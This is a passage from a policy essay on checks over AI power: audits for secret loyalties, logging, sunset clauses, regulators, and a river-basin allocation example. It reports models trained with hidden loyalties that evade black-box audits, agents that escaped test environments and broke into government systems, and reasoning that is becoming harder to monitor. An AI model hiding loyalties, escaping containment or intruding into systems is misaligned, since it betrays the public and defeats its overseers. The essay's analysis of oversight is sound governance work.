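Law-following AI also does not protect people from bad laws. In an autocracy, it could report dissidents very reliably. An elected leader with an obedient legislature could legalize the next step. Some harmful uses may not be illegal because, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, lawmakers wrote existing laws for people. A police officer does little harm by reading a few public posts, but an AI that reads everybody's posts every day could map an entire opposition movement.

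Law-following AI is therefore most useful against flagrantly illegal orders, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament. Even in those cases, it depends on alignment methods that nobody can yet guarantee. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such problems, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not intended to present a consensus.

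### Finding hidden loyalties

An AI might pass every legal test and still favour one person whenever it can do so unnoticed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that escape "black-box" audits, in which the auditor can only ask the model questions. It also mentions a publicly deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

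Auditors can practise on models built with known hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. In Anthropic's earlier *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know it to investigate. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman appear to describe this exercise in *Conflict of Interest*, where they report that auditors succeeded only if they had the model's weights and training data. An exercise with a few teams and one planted objective can't show how often real audits would work, but the result is a good reason to give auditors more than chat access.

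Dillingham and colleagues are most concerned about who does the auditing. In the United States, every institution that can now evaluate frontier models for the government belongs to the executive branch. They have good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign country, but little reason to check for loyalty to the president. The executive branch also has a lot of influence over the companies, so a company might make its model favour the president without being asked. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control chip exports and antitrust cases.

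Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models the government uses. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial models, since many officials use the same ones as the public. Such tests would make it much harder to hide a loyalty in an ordinary office assistant, but they wouldn't cover a classified military model.

Officials could also get a clean model approved and then retrain it. To prevent this, auditors could record a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and compare it with that of the model in use. A Congress controlled by the president's party might appoint lenient auditors, so the opposition should be able to choose some of them and order tests itself.

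### Outside audits and expiry dates

An audit is a weak check if its results go only to the company's own board, as under the White House commitment of September 2026. Two incidents that Görgen describes show why reports should also go to people outside the company. OpenAI hadn't noticed its agents' intrusions into US government websites until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. In the other incident, OpenAI learned in August that an agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox.

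For AI inside government, Forethought suggests keeping full logs as official records and automatically sending suspicious cases to a court or a legislative committee. It argues that AI is in principle much easier to audit than people, because AI thinks "out loud" and leaves records. That advantage is shrinking, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Logs should therefore record what an AI did, including the data it opened and the commands it sent. Somebody outside the agency should hold a copy, because an agency that controls the only log can delete it. The AI's supplier often can't hold that copy, since government contracts may forbid suppliers to keep any data.

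Expiry dates, or sunset clauses, end an AI system's authority unless a legislature or another outside body renews it. They are most useful for emergency powers, which leaders rarely give up voluntarily. But lawmakers can renew a power without much thought by putting it in a large bill that has to pass, so each renewal should have its own vote and a published record of what the system did.

Expiry also works only if people can still do without the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recounts how the UK government used an algorithm to assign school grades after cancelling exams in 2020, then dropped the results after a public outcry and used teachers' assessments instead. That was possible because the teachers still knew their pupils. A welfare agency that had dismissed all its caseworkers would have no such fallback, so legislators would probably renew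 its AI every time. Agencies could guard against this by practising for a week each year without the AI.

### One regulator or several

American states have written most of the country's binding rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

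These laws overlap, so a company may have to report one incident to three states. That is a small burden for a firm with half a billion dollars in revenue, and a governor who wanted to protect a local company couldn't keep the other two states from learning about the incident. Overlap becomes more wasteful when rules conflict, or when each state demands its own version of the same expensive test. One state could accept another's audit while keeping the right to ask for more.

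Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

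Keeping the state laws would make this a nested system, with a federal minimum that states could exceed. But states could only add restrictions, so if the Commerce Department blocked a model to punish its maker, no state could lift the block. The same department, which answers to the president, imposed the June 2026 controls on Anthropic. A federal regulator would be safer if it had to publish its reasons and a court could review a block within days.

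The European Union has a stronger central regulator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

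The case also shows how a gap in a central law can affect everyone under it. Some lawyers argue that the EU's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the gap exists in all 27 member countries. With separate national laws, some countries might have closed it, though few could have afforded a regulator able to take on such large companies.

Schiff (2026) describes much the same trade-off in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*. A central regime concentrates authority and can save money through scale, while separate institutions may be less likely to fail or be captured all at once. Separate regulators also let companies shop around for the most lenient one. This is less of a problem for rules about sales, because a company that moves its headquarters still has to obey European law to sell in Europe. It is a serious problem for rules about training and internal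 testing, because a company can move that work elsewhere, and an agent that escapes can attack computers anywhere. The case for a common minimum standard is therefore strongest for training and internal testing, before a model goes on sale.

### A global institution or a network

Only international rules could set such a minimum everywhere. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 members of the United Nations took part in a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The dialogue gives every country a place to speak but does not carry out inspections.

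In September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for stronger controls on frontier AI, which more than 30 mostly European countries signed. According to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reports. They also propose exploring a new international institution that could set standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and convene states when AI passes certain capability levels.

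Komaitis supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. Governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies, so Komaitis would first build expertise in many countries and then connect it. The internet works in a similar way. One organization develops technical standards, several regional ones manage addresses, and another coordinates names, but none runs the whole network. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own incident-response teams. In 1990, a forum called FIRST began helping those teams share information across borders.

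For AI, this would mean a network of evaluation institutes that could reproduce one another's tests. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Komaitis wants common methods, accreditation, secure ways to share sensitive findings, and controlled access to models.

Institutes that all run the same tests will tend to miss the same dangers. They could reduce this risk by reporting results in a common format but keeping some of their tests different and secret.

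The internet is a less helpful model for enforcement. A network has a strong reason to follow the shared technical standards because it can't exchange data properly without them. An AI developer that skips a safety test faces no automatic penalty and may gain several weeks on its rivals. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and doesn't suggest copying the internet's institutions, but a network of experts can still discover a danger and lack the power to make anyone stop.

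A global institution could help with that only if the countries that host the leading developers accepted its authority. It would also be an attractive target for capture. The two proposals can be combined if the institution has a narrow job, such as checking that countries keep to agreed limits, and relies on the network for its evidence. It wouldn't need to build models or hold their weights, so anyone who captured it would gain much less.

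### The Digital Gorilla

*The Digital Gorilla* proposes a broader system of checks. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They don't claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights. They argue that AI already shapes decisions so heavily that treating it as just another product hides where power lies. (The gorilla in the title is the proverbial 800-pound one that sits wherever it wants.)

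Each actor can limit the others. People can vote, strike or refuse to use a system. The state can ban an AI or require a way to switch it off, and a business can restrict what its models are able to do. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues then divide the work of governing AI between two layers:

- **Local bodies** could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and its authority would expire unless they renewed it. People could overrule it in high-stakes cases.
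- **Central bodies** could demand evidence from companies and ban AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. They would also provide public AI, so that people and governments needn't depend entirely on businesses.

Authority could move between the layers as conditions changed. For instance, a sharp rise in market concentration could trigger a review.

This is a useful way to look for missing checks, but counting AI as one of the actors doing the checking is less convincing. The article's examples of how AI limits the others are mostly dangers, such as manipulating people's choices, manipulating prices and undermining the state with misinformation. A company that can retrain its AI whenever it likes controls that AI, so the two are a single centre of power. If nobody can retrain the AI, its power to block the other actors is a threat to them. Law-following AI avoids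 some of this difficulty, because its refusals rest on laws that people can change.

A local veto works best when an AI system's effects stay local. A town can reasonably refuse facial recognition in its streets, but it shouldn't be able to veto a safety system for a national power grid. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They recommend small central bodies with a lot of authority, which would act faster but be more attractive targets for capture.

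### A hypothetical river basin

Suppose 40 irrigation districts share one river, and an AI system forecasts its flow and advises how much water each district should take. In a central design, a national ministry runs the system and its advice is binding. In a nested design, the districts share control through a basin council. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles as tools for aligning AI agents with the organizations that use them, and the principles can also guide the council.

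1. **Boundaries:** Only the 40 districts may take irrigation water, and a gauge at each intake marks where shared water becomes the district's own. The AI has no say over the ditches beyond it.
2. **Fit:** Each district chooses its crops and watering times. Districts that use more water pay more towards the gauges and the AI.
3. **Participation:** Delegates from the districts, downstream towns and fisheries set the AI's objective. Changing it takes the votes of 27 districts, including a majority of both the upstream and the downstream ones, and the consent of the towns and fisheries.
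4. **Monitoring:** Farmers may inspect any gauge on foot. The council publishes every forecast next to what the river actually did.
5. **Graduated sanctions:** A district that takes too much gets a warning and returns the water. Repeated offences bring fines. The AI's supplier also faces steps, from explaining a bad forecast to losing the contract.
6. **Conflict resolution:** Three delegates from uninvolved districts, chosen by lot, hear a dispute within three days. Either side can appeal to a court later.
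7. **Recognition:** National law protects each district's right to a share of the water, so the ministry can't remove it by changing the software.
8. **Nesting:** Farmers manage their own ditches, districts divide water among farmers, and the council divides it among districts. The national government sets the minimum flow that must reach the sea and the safety rules for the dam.

The two designs therefore give authority to different people.

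| Decision | Central design | Nested design |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | The ministry | The council, within national limits |
| Who holds the data? | The ministry | Districts keep farm records; gauge readings are public |
| Who chooses the model? | The ministry | The council, for three years at a time, with a separate team producing a second forecast |
| Who may refuse an allocation? | Nobody | A district may use less than its share or appeal a cut, but may not take more while it waits |
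| Who can stop the AI? | The ministry | The council or any ten districts, after which fixed shares apply |
| Who settles disputes? | The ministry's own appeals office | The panel chosen by lot, then the courts |

The fixed shares make it possible to stop the AI without cutting off the water. The rule against taking more during an appeal protects the districts downstream, which would otherwise lose water during every delay.

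### A drought and a faulty forecast

In a normal year, the river supplies 4,000 units of irrigation water, 100 to each of 40 districts, half in spring and half in summer. A district's harvest is limited by the drier season, so 70% of the usual water in one season means at most 70% of the usual harvest. In a normal year, twenty districts each grow fruit worth 300, and the other twenty each grow grain worth 100.

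A drought then cuts the supply to 2,800 units, and the AI forecasts it correctly. The ministry has told the AI to maximize the total value of the harvest, so the AI gives the fruit districts their usual 100 units each and the grain districts 40 each. The fruit districts lose nothing and each grain district loses 60, for a total loss of 1,200.

Under the council's rules, every district starts with 70 units of water, and districts can then sell water to each other. Without any sales, each fruit district would lose 90 and each grain district 30, for a total of 2,400. Each fruit district would like to buy 30 units. If each can arrange to buy only 15 in time, the fruit districts end up with 85 units each and the grain districts with 55, and the total loss is 1,800. At a price of 2 per unit, each fruit district is 75 worse off than usual and each grain district 15.

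So the central design saves more of the harvest, by 600, but puts the whole loss on the poorer grain districts. The ministry could choose to compensate them.

Now suppose the drought is just as bad, but the AI has misread the mountain snow and forecasts a normal year. The ministry releases the usual 2,000 units in spring, which leaves 800 for the summer. Its best option then is to give each fruit district 40 of the 50 units it needs and the grain districts nothing. The fruit districts lose 60 each and the grain districts lose everything, for a total loss of 3,200.

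The council has a second forecast, which uses the districts' own snow measurements and correctly predicts 2,800 units. The council's rules require it to plan for the lower forecast if the two differ by more than 10%, so it shares out the water just as it did in the first drought and loses 1,800 again.

This protection disappears if the second forecast relies on the same faulty snow data, because the council would then also release too much water in spring. With half of the useful sales completed in summer, it would lose 4,000, more than the ministry would. A false alarm also does harm, because holding back water in the spring of a normal year reduces the harvest even if there is plenty in summer.

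| Situation | Loss under the ministry | Loss under the council |
|---|---|---|
| Drought, correct forecast | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Drought, only the AI's forecast is wrong | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| Drought, both forecasts are wrong | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Normal year, second forecast gives a false alarm | 0 | 1,800 |

If we ignore false alarms and shared errors, the council does better on average only if the AI misses more than 30% of droughts. A good AI would probably miss fewer. The second forecast is worth having for the council if it catches at least nine real errors for every eleven false alarms.

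The council could close most of its gap with the ministry by using AI to match buyers and sellers of water. If every useful sale went through in time, the council's loss in a correctly forecast drought would fall to 1,200, the same as the ministry's. The ministry could pay for a second forecast and avoid much of its loss when the first one was wrong. But the ministry could ignore the warning, as China's leaders ignored Peng Dehuai's in 1959, whereas the council's rules would require the council to act.

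The designs also differ in how easily someone could abuse them. A minister who wanted to punish a district for voting the wrong way could change the AI's objective slightly and blame the drought. Under the council, the same change would need 27 districts and the consent of the towns and fisheries, and the public gauges would show who had lost water. But 27 districts might still be able to agree with the towns to take water from the other 13. Those 13 would then need the national law that protects their shares, and a court willing to enforce it against their neighbours.
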